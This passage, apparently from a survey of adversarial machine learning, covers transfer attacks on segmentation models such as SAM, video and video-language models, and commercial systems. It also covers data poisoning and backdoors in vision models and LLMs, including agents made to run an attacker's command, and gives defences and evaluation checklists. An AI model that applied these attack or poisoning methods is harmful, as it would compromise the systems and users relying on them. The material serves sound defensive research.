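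A longer synonym list would cover more attacks, but it can include words that differ in tone, because programs usually build these lists from words with similar embeddings. If "laughable" is listed as a synonym for "funny", a certificate guarantees that "a laughable story" gets the same label as "a funny story", and one of those labels is wrong. Random masking makes this problem worse, because it certifies the label against every possible replacement, including "dull" for "warm". An owner should have people read a sample of the permitted rewordings before treating certified accuracy as a measure of correct behaviour.

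Paraphrase is the largest gap because it can change length, order and vocabulary at once. No certificate described here covers more than a small part of those changes. Jia and colleagues thought interval bounds could in principle handle typos, though typos create more variants of each word than synonyms do.

A synonym certificate would prove very little for the spam filter in the earlier threat model, because the attacker may reword everything and add 100 words. The filter's owner could start with adversarial training on embeddings, in the style of FreeLB++, add real evasive emails to the training data as they arrive, and test the filter with paraphrases and label-only attacks. A certificate is more useful when the owner knows which changes to expect, for example from rewriting software that uses a fixed thesaurus.

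## Attacks that carry over between models and kinds of input

In principle, a strong white-box test also covers transfer attacks, because an attacker who knows less about a model cannot do more damage. In practice, white-box attacks sometimes fail to find the most damaging perturbation, and one computed on another model may then do more harm. An owner who keeps a model secret may also test only query attacks and so miss transfer attacks.

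Good surrogates are easy to find because developers build many systems on the same few public networks. An attacker may not even need to know what task the target system performs.

### From one segmenter to another

A perturbation computed on one segmentation model (the surrogate) often does much less harm to another (the target). Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *SegTrans*. First, segmentation models use context, so the target may still recognise a perturbed motorcycle by the rider sitting on it. Second, the perturbation tends to fit the features that matter to the surrogate, and heatmaps show that different networks rely on different parts of the same object.

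Their attack hides most of the picture from the surrogate. At each step, it divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each cell and sets everything else to zero. It does this five times, which gives five masks m₁ to m₅, and then raises the total loss

Σⱼ L(θ, (x + δ) · mⱼ, y)

With most of the context gone, the perturbation has to damage each object directly. The random rectangles also make it harder for the perturbation to fit one fixed set of features.

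One test on Pascal VOC at 8/255 used FCN, an early segmentation network, with a ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate. The target was DeepLabV3+ with the larger ResNet-101. PGD lowered the target's mIoU from 75.6% to 37.7%, an older attack using several surrogates lowered it to 25.7%, and SegTrans lowered it to 13.0%. Part of SegTrans's advantage may come from making larger changes within the same budget. The image-quality scores that Song and colleagues report imply a typical change of about 7.6 brightness levels per value for SegTrans and 3.3 for PGD. Running PGD with larger steps would make the comparison fairer.

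Song and colleagues' results show that the surrogate's backbone matters a great deal, although they conclude that the choice of surrogate matters little. The table gives the mIoU of the same target, in per cent, after SegTrans attacks from twelve surrogates.

| Surrogate | ResNet-101 backbone | ResNet-50 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2.1 | 13.0 | 40.6 |
| PSPNet | 16.1 | 17.5 | 41.9 |
| DeepLabV1 | 2.3 | 14.1 | 37.6 |
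| DeepLabV3+ | 5.1 (the target itself) | 16.8 | 50.7 |

The least effective surrogate has the target's architecture but a different backbone. An FCN with the target's backbone does more damage than the same attack computed on the target itself, so an owner who tested only that white-box attack would have underestimated the possible damage. An owner who adds a secret decoder to a public backbone should assume that attackers have a good surrogate. All four architectures are convolutional designs from 2014 to 2018, so the table doesn't show how well attacks transfer between transformers.

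### Segmenters that take prompts

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), from 2023, marks whatever object the user points to with a click or a box. An attack that erases an object for one click may fail if the user clicks somewhere else. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, avoided this problem by attacking SAM's image encoder φ, which runs once per image without using the prompt:

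max over δ of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If the encoder's output is far enough from the original, no prompt can recover a good mask. The experiment testing this used 589 objects in 100 ADE20K images, with one click per object. The table shows the average IoU in per cent.

| Attack | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation for each image | 59.9 | 16.7 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
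| One perturbation for all images | 59.9 | 59.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The universal perturbation, computed on 100 other images, needs a budget several times larger to do similar damage, but the attacker can then add it to any image without further computation.

SAM2, from 2024, extends SAM to video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and SAM2 follows it using a memory of earlier frames. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried existing attacks on both models at 10/255. The DarkSAM attack cut SAM's score by 98% but SAM2's by only 22%. They attribute the difference mainly to the stored prompt and the memory, which help SAM2 correct a damaged frame. That is probably not the whole explanation, because under DarkSAM, SAM2 still had an average mIoU of 59% on video and 61% on single frames, where memory cannot help. The newer encoder may also be harder to attack,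 as Zhou and colleagues suggest.

The UAP-SAM2 attack adds the same perturbation to every frame of every video. It moves the encoder's features away from those of the clean frame, and also moves the features of consecutive frames apart so that the memory no longer matches the current frame. With point prompts, mIoU on three video datasets fell to between 34% and 42%, from a clean average of over 76%.

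SAM3, from November 2025, also accepts a noun phrase such as "yellow bus" and marks every matching object. It gives each candidate i the score

sᵢ = qᵢ · p

where qᵢ is the probability that the candidate matches the phrase and p is the probability that the image contains such an object at all. In the tests below, a candidate needs a score of 0.5 to survive. A candidate with q = 0.9 passes easily when p = 0.95, but lowering p to 0.5 reduces its score to 0.45. In theory, then, an attacker could erase every mask by changing one number.

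Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, tested this idea as part of a universal attack at 8/255. Without an attack, SAM3's masks had an average precision of 59.4% over five datasets. Targeting p alone lowered it to 57.3%, targeting q alone to 37.5%, and targeting their product to 18.7%. The same perturbation, computed on only 100 images, lowered SAM3.1's average precision from 45.8% to 13.7% without adjustment. On video, altering only the first of 15 frames lowered precision on the other 14 by four percentage points, so memory can also pass the damage on to later frames.

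A month later, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvPCS, a perturbation meant to work for clicks, boxes and phrases. The method finds the prompts that best resist the attack and optimises the perturbation against them. At 10/255, it lowered SAM3's mIoU for phrases from 68.5% to zero on video from SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM3. On YouTube videos, mIoU fell from 85.3% to 6.3% for clicks but only from 88.3% to 39.6% for boxes. Boxes are probably harder to defeat because they give the model the object's location and approximate size.

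The two SAM3 studies got very different results with UAP-SAM2. Wang and colleagues found that it hardly affected SAM3, lowering average precision from 59.4% to 56.8%. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, most of whom had worked on that attack, it lowered average mIoU on still images from 81.7% to 11.6%. The metrics and datasets differ, but the amount of training probably matters more, and an attack may seem harmless in a replication just because training stopped too early. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 passes over 1,500 frames at 10/255, while Wang and colleagues made one pass over 100 images at 8/255.

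### From images to video

An attacker can also fool a video classifier without having a video model. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, used networks trained only on ImageNet photographs. For each frame xᵢ, their attack solves

min over δᵢ of cos(g(xᵢ + δᵢ), g(xᵢ)), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

where g is the output of one of the image network's intermediate layers. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker then puts the altered frames back in order. The attack needs no labels, which is useful because ImageNet has no class for actions such as throwing a baseball.

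An attack can lower the correct class's score just by turning the features. Suppose a frame has the features (3, 4) and the correct class has the weights (0.6, 0.8), so its score is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If the attack turns the features to (4, −3), their length stays the same but the score becomes 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The attacker computes this change on an image network, so it affects the video network only if the two respond to similar patterns. Wei and colleagues found some similarity between the two networks' features, which they attribute to the similar convolutions in both kinds of network.

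The attack succeeded on an average of 77.9% of Kinetics-400 clips and 65.7% of UCF-101 clips. The six target models were versions of three architectures from 2018 to 2020. Wei and colleagues had trained them from scratch, so they shared no weights with the image networks. But all six were built on 3D versions of ResNet, and one of the four image networks was a ResNet.

Tang and colleagues disguise a clip without queries or an iterative search. They take an unrelated video, compute which pixels in its fastest-moving frame most affect a network's output, and add a faint copy of that map to every frame of the clip. This fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of clips. However, they allow the attacker to compute the map on C3D or I3D, so these figures may not reflect transfer to an unfamiliar architecture. In a more informative test on two video language models, more than 70% of 60 violent, criminal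 or pornographic clips evaded detection.

Video language models combine a visual encoder with a language model to answer questions about a clip. In *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used BLIP-2, a model for still images and text, to attack four video language models released in 2023 or 2024. Their attack changes BLIP-2's image features and moves them away from a correct caption. It computes perturbations for selected frames and copies them to neighbouring frames, because the attacker doesn't know which frames the target will sample. The table shows success rates, in per cent, on questions about short videos.

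| Source of the perturbation | Chat-UniVi | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | VideoChat | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, method of Wei and colleagues | 32.2 | 33.4 | 41.1 | 36.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 74.9 |
| Video-LLaMA | 14.9 | 32.2 | 17.5 | 64.1 (white-box) |

Attacks built on BLIP-2 worked better against Video-LLaMA than attacks built on Video-LLaMA itself. The two highest rates in BLIP-2's row are for VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, which both use parts of BLIP-2. As with the segmenters, shared components probably matter more than whether the surrogate and target take the same kind of input.

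### Public video encoders

Developers often start from a public video encoder and either add a small network on top or adjust the encoder for their own task. In *From Pretrain to Pain*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker could do with only the public encoder and no knowledge of the final task. Their attack pushes the encoder's output away from what it would be for the unaltered video and makes the outputs for neighbouring frames less alike. The perturbation budget was 8/255 except in the test on commercial models.

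One task was to find when each action in a long video starts and ends, with VideoMAE (2022) as the public encoder. The attack cut the average precision of ActionFormer, which uses such an encoder unchanged, from 50.4% to 0.1%. It cut that of AdaTAD, whose developers had fine-tuned VideoMAE, from 53.2% to 4.1%. A plain iterative attack on the encoder's output left ActionFormer at 7.6% and AdaTAD at 21.1%. Fine-tuning therefore makes transfer harder, but a better attack can overcome most of that advantage.

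Lu and colleagues then attacked video language models through their visual encoders. Using the encoder LanguageBind (2023), they changed 42% of the answers that VideoLLaVA (2023) had got right across 20 tasks. Using SigLIP (2023), they changed 61% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers across three tasks. An existing attack that adds momentum to the gradient changed 59%, so in this case access to the right encoder mattered far more than the new losses.

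Perturbations computed on SigLIP also worked against commercial models, changing 48.8% of correct answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 33.3% from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. This test covered only action recognition and used a budget of 16/255, twice as large as in the other tests. Both models date from 2025 and both companies have since released newer ones, so these rates don't describe current models. Noise alone may change some answers, so a repeat of the test would need random noise of the same strength for comparison.

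### Does a second sensor help?

Using two sensors doesn't necessarily protect a classifier, because an attacker may need to deceive only one. Armory tests this with a classifier that assigns satellite scenes to 17 climate zones from a radar image and an optical image. Its accuracy is 58.3% on clean images. A patch covering 5% of either image, with the other left untouched, lowers accuracy to zero, and JPEG compression doesn't help as a defence.

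The classifier processes the radar and optical images in separate networks and combines them only in the final layer. If that layer is an ordinary weighted sum, each class's score is a radar part plus an optical part, with no limit on how much either can contribute. Suppose the correct class leads a rival by 3 points in the radar part and 4 in the optical part. An attacker who changes the radar lead from +3 to −5 reverses the decision without changing the optical part, because the total lead falls from 7 to −1.

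The system could limit each sensor's contribution, or make a separate prediction from each of the two sensors and raise an alarm if they differ. However, a difference wouldn't show which sensor is under attack. A third sensor with its own prediction would allow a majority vote, as long as the attacker can reach only one sensor.

The results on Armory's simulated driving scenes are more encouraging. One object detector uses only colour images, and another also uses depth. The attacker may change only the colours, by adding a patch that must look as if it were printed and placed in the scene. The table shows mean average precision before and after the attack.

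| Patch | Colour only | Colour and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.48 |
| Medium | 0.48 → 0.24 | 0.58 → 0.56 |
| Large | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.46 → 0.42 |

These figures come from only ten images per patch size, but the gap is large and consistent. The gap doesn't show that one way of combining sensors is better than another, because the attacks and tasks also differ. The satellite attacker can set the patch's pixels to any values and needs to change only one label, while the driving attacker has to work within the scene's lighting against a detector that makes many local decisions. Armory specifies fusion in the last layer for the satellite model but gives no fusion design for the driving detector.

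Depth seems to help mainly against false objects, probably because the depth sensor still measures a flat board whatever colours are on it. With small patches, the number of false objects per image rose from 0.8 to 7.6 for the colour-only detector and from 0 to 1.2 for the detector with depth. The share of real objects missed rose only from 37% to 40% without depth and from 35% to 36% with it. We can learn little from the test about an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian, or one who builds a solid object that changes the depth image as well.

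### Shared image and text embeddings

Some of these systems use an encoder trained on images and their captions, such as CLIP or SigLIP. Training moves each image's embedding closer to the embedding of its own caption and away from the embeddings of other captions. A program can then classify a photograph by checking whether its embedding is closer to the embedding of "a pedestrian" or "a lamp post", and a language model can take the same image embedding as input.

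Sharing an encoder saves work, but it gives all these systems the same weak point. A perturbation that moves an image's embedding can affect classification, search and captioning at once, and the attacker only needs to know which encoder the systems use. A shared encoder also weakens some detectors. For instance, checking a video classifier's label against a vision-language model adds little protection if both use the same encoder.

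Retraining only the layers after the encoders doesn't seem to help much. Wang and colleagues froze SAM3's image and text encoders and trained the later layers on attacked images. Average precision under the original perturbation rose only from 18.7% to 20.8%. They also computed a new perturbation against the retrained model, but it did less damage, leaving average precision at 32.3%. An attacker would keep using the original perturbation, so 20.8% is the better measure of the defence. As a defence, combining SAM3's answers to four wordings of each phrase lowered precision on clean images from 59.4% to 16.6%.

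The more promising defence is to make the encoder itself robust. The owner keeps a frozen copy φ of the original encoder and trains a new one, φ′, to solve

min over φ′ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ′(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂² ]

This training method reverses Croce and Hein's attack. Its inner step searches for the change to the image that moves the embedding furthest, and training brings the embedding back to its original value. The method needs no labels or captions. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones on clean images, the owner can put φ′ into existing systems without retraining the rest of them.

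The training is as slow as other adversarial training, but the owner does it only once for all the systems that share the encoder, and it adds no delay when they run. The larger drawback is likely to be lower accuracy on clean images. The robust ImageNet backbone used for segmentation, for example, lost about eight points of clean accuracy in gaining robustness at 4/255. That network was trained on labels for a single task, so the owner of a shared encoder should measure the drop in accuracy on each task that uses it.

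Training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 may not be enough, since the universal attacks on SAM3 used 8/255 and 10/255, and the test on commercial models used 16/255. As with any defence, a fair test has to attack φ′ itself, and then the complete system built on it.

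## Attacks on training data and on privacy

An owner who builds on a public encoder also inherits whatever that encoder learned from its training data. If someone tampered with the data, the model may contain a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it err whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so tests on clean data won't reveal the backdoor. A robustness test can also miss it, because the trigger may be a larger change than the test's perturbation budget allows. Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove the backdoor. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) describes an attack on pre-trained language models whose backdoor survived fine-tuning.

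### How a backdoor differs by task

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Some training samples contain the trigger and have the wrong label. Training then minimises

Σ L(θ, x, y) over clean samples + Σ L(θ, x*, y*) over poisoned samples

where x* is an input with the trigger and y* is the attacker's label. The two sums hardly conflict, because clean samples don't contain the trigger. The network can therefore learn both the task and the exception.

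In segmentation, the label assigns a class to every pixel, so a backdoor can change one class and leave the others alone. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) made a DeepLabV3 model label cars as road whenever a trigger picture appeared in a street scene. The picture covered about 0.6% of the image and did not touch the cars. It could affect distant pixels because segmentation models use the surrounding image to classify each pixel. On images with the trigger, mIoU for the other classes was 71.1%, against 71.4% for an unpoisoned network.

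When 1% of the training images were poisoned, about 30 in all, the trigger made the model label 67% of car pixels as road. Lan and colleagues also filmed a printed trigger outdoors, and it worked on 60% to 64% of car pixels. Nesti and colleagues' printed adversarial patches had much less effect on a real road, so a backdoor may be the more practical attack for someone with access to the training data.

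Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the Pixels*, built several backdoors. One makes a network detect cars on an empty road, another affects only one marked object, and a third works only on red cars. An attack that made the network label cars as road succeeded 94% of the time, but the same attack on trains succeeded only 1%. Trains are rare in the dataset, so the network had few examples from which to learn the backdoor.

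A video trigger can be the same in every frame or vary over time. *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) spreads a faint pattern across the whole clip, so checking frames one at a time would not reveal it. *Look, Listen, and Attack* (2023) raises the possibility that a classifier could destroy a trigger by sampling several short, cropped clips from a video. Sampling alone may not be enough, since Li and colleagues' trigger still succeeded 96% of the time on one network after they dropped half the frames.

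Triggers in text include rare words, fixed sentences, writing styles and sentence structures, all of which appear in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025). An early attack on LSTM classifiers succeeded more than 99% of the time with a trigger sentence in 3% of the training texts. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to work as agents that type commands into a computer. Their backdoor made an agent run the attacker's command when a request contained a certain kind of file path. Although the attack targeted agents, it is relevant to text classification because many classifiers start from language models trained on similar web data.

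| Study | Data poisoned | Clean performance (unpoisoned model) | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, Lan and colleagues | 10% of images | 73.1% mIoU (73.6%) | 95.1% of car pixels become road |
| Video, Li and colleagues, SlowFast on UCF-101 | 20% of clips | 81.0% accuracy (84.5%) | 97.9% of clips get the attacker's label |
| Text, Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 0.1% of pretraining text | 67.2% of commands begin correctly (64.6%) | 92.7% of prompts, in at least one of 32 tries |

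The last figure would require only about an 8% chance of success per try, if every prompt had the same chance and the tries were independent.

A backdoor test also needs an unpoisoned model as a control, because the trigger may cause errors by itself. Lan and colleagues' clean network labelled only 0.13% of car pixels as road, and Hu and colleagues' clean models never produced the attacker's command. Style triggers, however, can cause many errors without poisoning. On one hate-speech dataset in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), poisoning raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, so rewriting the text caused nearly all the errors.

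### How few documents are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every size produce gibberish after a trigger. With 100 documents the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the data, which made attacks on large language models seem impractical.

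The same pattern held for fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack. Adding clean data is therefore not a reliable defence.

However, gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues included that training, and with 2,500 poisoned documents, their largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The 1.4% comes from a single training run and a weaker kind of trigger than the file path, but it suggests that a few hundred documents may not be enough to teach a more complicated behaviour.

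It is also unclear whether larger models are at greater risk. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack rose from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite trend when they planted opinions about competing companies. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 709 million. Their poison had no trigger, so later training may have been more likely to correct it.

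### Checking where the data came from

The earliest defence is to record who supplied and labelled each sample, and to have people check some of the labels. If 10% of the masks in a road dataset show cars as road, a check of 50 random images would miss all of them only 0.5% of the time. If 1% do, the same check would miss them all 61% of the time, and the owner would have to check about 300 images for a 95% chance of finding one. Clean-label attacks get past this check because they alter the inputs and keep the correct labels.

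Random checks are very unlikely to find poisoned documents in pretraining text. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 250 that Souly and colleagues planted were about one in a million of the largest model's training documents. Trusting well-known sites doesn't solve the problem either, since most of the data comes from elsewhere. Wikipedia, for example, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one large training set. Graf and colleagues simulated web crawling and filtering and estimated that planted comments could reach the training data through 0.13% of web documents.

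An automatic filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 are still enough for the gibberish attack.

### Filtering by activations or unusual words

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced a method for finding poisoned examples in a classifier's training data, and tested it on images and film reviews. The model's owner trains a network on the suspect data, records the activations of its last hidden layer, and splits each class's activations into two clusters. The network labels a genuine "stop sign" image by the sign and a poisoned one by the trigger, so the two should land in different clusters. The method can fail on images when the trigger is a single pixel, because the clusters then don't separate well, according to *An Overview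 of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

On Li and colleagues' video data, activation clustering found none of the poisoned clips and flagged 9% of the clean ones. This may be partly because the attack relabelled 20% of the clips from every other class as the target class, adding about 1,900 poisoned clips to a class with about 95 real ones. A filter that treats the smaller cluster as suspicious would then flag the real clips. But simply counting the clips in each class would have exposed the attack, so it was less stealthy than the result suggests.

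This filter is poorly suited to segmentation because it groups images by label, and an image in a segmentation dataset has no single label. Zhang and colleagues tested a related detector, Beatrix, which looks for unusual statistics in a network's features. They used the largest class in each image as its label, but Beatrix did little better than chance. They explain that a segmentation backdoor changes labels only locally, so the statistics of the whole image stay almost normal.

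For text, a method called ONION looks for words that don't fit. It deletes each word in turn and computes

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text, a measure of how surprising a language model finds it, and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. If removing one meaningless word lowers the perplexity from 320 to 80, fᵢ is 240 and the filter deletes the word. ONION works well on rare words, but in the tests in *RAP* (2021) it failed against a natural sentence, since removing any one of its words hardly changes the perplexity. Style triggers also resist it, as *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) notes. It does no better with models that output whole sentences. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023), ONION missed far more poisoned inputs than it caught, because the attack kept the sentences grammatical.

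### Inspecting and repairing the finished model

An owner who can't check the training data can still examine the model for backdoors. Neural Cleanse, built for image classifiers, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign most inputs to a given class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that class is probably a backdoor's target. On video, Neural Cleanse flagged every backdoor whose trigger Li and colleagues had added separately to each frame, but missed the one whose trigger was spread over time. In segmentation the search is larger, because a network with 19 classes has 342 possible pairs of victim and target class.

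STRIP, another defence built for image classifiers, alters each input in several ways and flags it if the prediction stays unusually stable. Pruning removes parts of the network that are mostly inactive on clean data. The table shows results for Li and colleagues' spread-out trigger and for Zhang and colleagues' attack, which makes a model label cars as road.

| Defence | Video | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
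| STRIP | Catches 26% of triggered clips, with 15% false alarms | No better than chance |
| Pruning | Success falls from 97.9% to 86.8% (with fine-tuning) | Success falls from 94.3% to 93.4% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data | – | Success falls from 94.3% to 52.9% |

Fine-tuning on clean data was the most effective defence in Lan and colleagues' tests, cutting the success rates of their two strongest attacks from over 95% to 29% and 55%. Those rates still leave the model seriously vulnerable, and fine-tuning requires its owner to have a trustworthy set of images.

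Language models allow a different kind of inspection because they sometimes repeat their training data. The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner generates text from the suspect model and checks whether the trigger appears. In a test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), users obsessed with Harry Potter triggered the backdoor. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to Harry Potter. A new scoring method ranked that text second, between two strings of numbers, so a person reading the top few results might have noticed it.

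Researchers can also examine a model's internal features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied features in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that they separated prompts containing a trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Features that detected the trigger did not always control the model's response to it, but switching off certain other features suppressed that response. The researchers already knew the trigger, whereas an owner inspecting an unfamiliar model usually does not.

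Tests of text defences also tend to use more poisoned data than an attacker may need. For example, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) poisons 10% of the samples outside the target class. A method that removes such a backdoor still needs to be tested against one planted with a few hundred documents.

### Membership inference

A model can reveal information about its training data even if nobody has tampered with that data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if all the scans in the training set came from people with the same disease. Models usually have a lower loss on records they were trained on, so in the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if its loss is below a threshold.

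An attacker can get one loss per image from a classifier but one per pixel from a segmenter. Suppose the loss in any one region is on average a tenth of a standard deviation lower for training images. If half the images come from the training set, an attacker who sees one region would guess correctly 52% of the time. Averaging 400 independent regions would widen the gap to two standard deviations and raise the attacker's accuracy to 84%. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the real gain is smaller than the number of pixels suggests.

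*Segmentations-Leak* (2019), the first study of membership inference against segmentation models, got its best results from maps of the loss across the image. Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, found that segmentation models can be considerably more vulnerable than classifiers under some threat models. They also studied an attacker who poisons the model to make membership easier to infer.

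### Extracting training text and adding noise

A generative model used as a classifier may be able to reproduce its training data, whereas a text classifier that returns only a label can't. To extract the data, an attacker generates many texts with the model and looks for those it gives an unusually high probability. In 2020 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2 this way, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. A company that fine-tunes a chat model on customers' emails to detect spam should therefore test whether the model can reproduce those emails.

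The main noise-based protection is differential privacy. During training, the owner caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total, which limits how much any one record can influence the model. If a membership attack wrongly accuses a share F of non-members, the share T of members it finds is at most

T ≤ eᵇ · F + d

Here d is a very small number and b is the privacy budget, which papers usually write as ε, the symbol also used for the unrelated perturbation budget. Ignoring d, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members can identify at most 2.7% of members when b = 1, and 20% when b = 3. At b = 5 the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer limits this attacker.

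Stricter privacy (a smaller b) requires more noise, which makes it harder for the model to learn the task. Chobola and colleagues found that protecting a segmentation model could reduce its accuracy too much or require more computation. Accuracy probably falls most on rare classes, because the model has few examples to learn from and the noise is harder to overcome.

The guarantee also weakens when several records contain the same information. If a phone number is in ten emails and b = 1 for each email, the effective b for the number is 10, which gives almost no protection. An owner should therefore remove duplicates and unnecessary personal details before training, whether or not the training adds noise.

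## Checking a robustness claim against strong tests and real attacks

Robust accuracy depends on how hard the testers attacked the model, and the testers are often the people who built the defence. A reader can check their work in these steps, which run roughly from the quickest to the slowest:

1. Compare the stated threat model with the attacker the system will face.
2. Check that the attacks targeted the whole system, including any filter, detector or random step.
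3. Check that accuracy had stopped falling when the attacks ended.
4. Look for signs that the model's gradients misled the attacks.
5. Count an input as correct only if it survived every attack, and exclude altered inputs that a person would label differently.
6. Work out the sampling error.
7. Look for tests by people with no stake in the defence, or run one if the model is public.

The fifth step can change a result greatly. If three attacks each leave 60% of inputs correct, their average is 60%, but a real attacker can pick whichever attack works on a given input. Robust accuracy is therefore 60% only if all three attacks fool the same inputs, and it could be zero if they fool mostly different ones.

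### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, another name for the obfuscated gradients that made DDC-AT look robust, hides damaging changes from an attack without removing them. Suppose we take the logistic regression that classified the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) as "yes" and add a filter that rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel now has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD, starting from the image, never moves. The model appears to withstand the attack, even though the altered image (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) passes through the filter unchanged and is still classified as "no". An attacker can find that image with BPDA, the method mentioned for video compression, which here computes the gradient as if the filter weren't there.

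If a one-step attack such as FGSM does more damage than an iterative attack such as PGD with the same budget, that is a sign of gradient masking. PGD could take the same single step and then improve on it, so a well-tuned PGD shouldn't do worse. If the model still gets 40% of inputs right under FGSM but 55% under PGD, the gradients close to the input are probably sending PGD in poor directions, while FGSM's single long step goes past that region.

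Error should also reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. An attacker who can set every pixel can replace a cat with a lorry, so if the model still classifies 20% of images correctly however large the budget, something is wrong with the attack. For a segmenter, pixel error should at least come close to 100%. For text, an unlimited budget destroys the meaning, so this test only shows whether the search works, not how robust the model is.

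It is also a warning sign if a transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, or if random noise causes errors where a gradient attack causes none.

These signs show that an attack was weak, but masking isn't the only possible cause. In the SegTrans tests, for instance, an attack computed on one surrogate did more damage to an ordinary segmenter than the same attack computed on the segmenter itself. A lack of warning signs doesn't prove robustness, so the tester still needs an attack designed for the defence.

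### Studies that broke published defences

Vassilev and colleagues describe three studies that each defeated many defences. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A 2018 study introduced BPDA and used it to defeat several defences that relied on masked gradients. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, even though their inventors had tried adaptive attacks on them.

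A common mistake is to attack a classifier but ignore the detector that comes with it. If the detector gives each input an alarm score D, an adaptive attacker can maximise

L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · D(x + δ)

where c sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding the alarm. A tester should try several values of c, since a large one may produce inputs that raise no alarm but keep their correct label.

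Tramèr and colleagues recommend designing a new attack for each defence instead of only running well-known ones. In a 2019 checklist, Carlini, Mądry and others also ask for a plot of accuracy against budget, evidence that the attacks converged, at least one attack that needs no gradients, and public code and model weights. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from the four leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that only half had released their code.

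### What to report for each task

Any robustness report should give the threat model, the clean score, the number of inputs and how the testers chose them. It should also describe every attack in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the loss, step size, number of steps and restarts. The table lists what else to report for each task.

| | Segmentation | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
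| Score | Pixel accuracy, class-wise and image-wise mIoU, and missed objects by size | Accuracy over all clips, and the fooling rate on clips the model first got right | Accuracy under attack, with and without texts whose correct label changed |
| Budget | Norm and ε, or the patch's physical size and distance | The same, plus the number of frames and whether the attacker knows where clips start | Permitted edits, similarity limits and synonym list |
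| Attack | Several losses, run until the score stops falling | Each kind of change in the threat model, with random patterns as a control for flicker | Search method, queries per text, and whether the attacker sees scores or only labels |
| Preparation | Resizing, cropping and tiling | Frame sampling and compression | Text length limit and, for a language model, the exact instruction |
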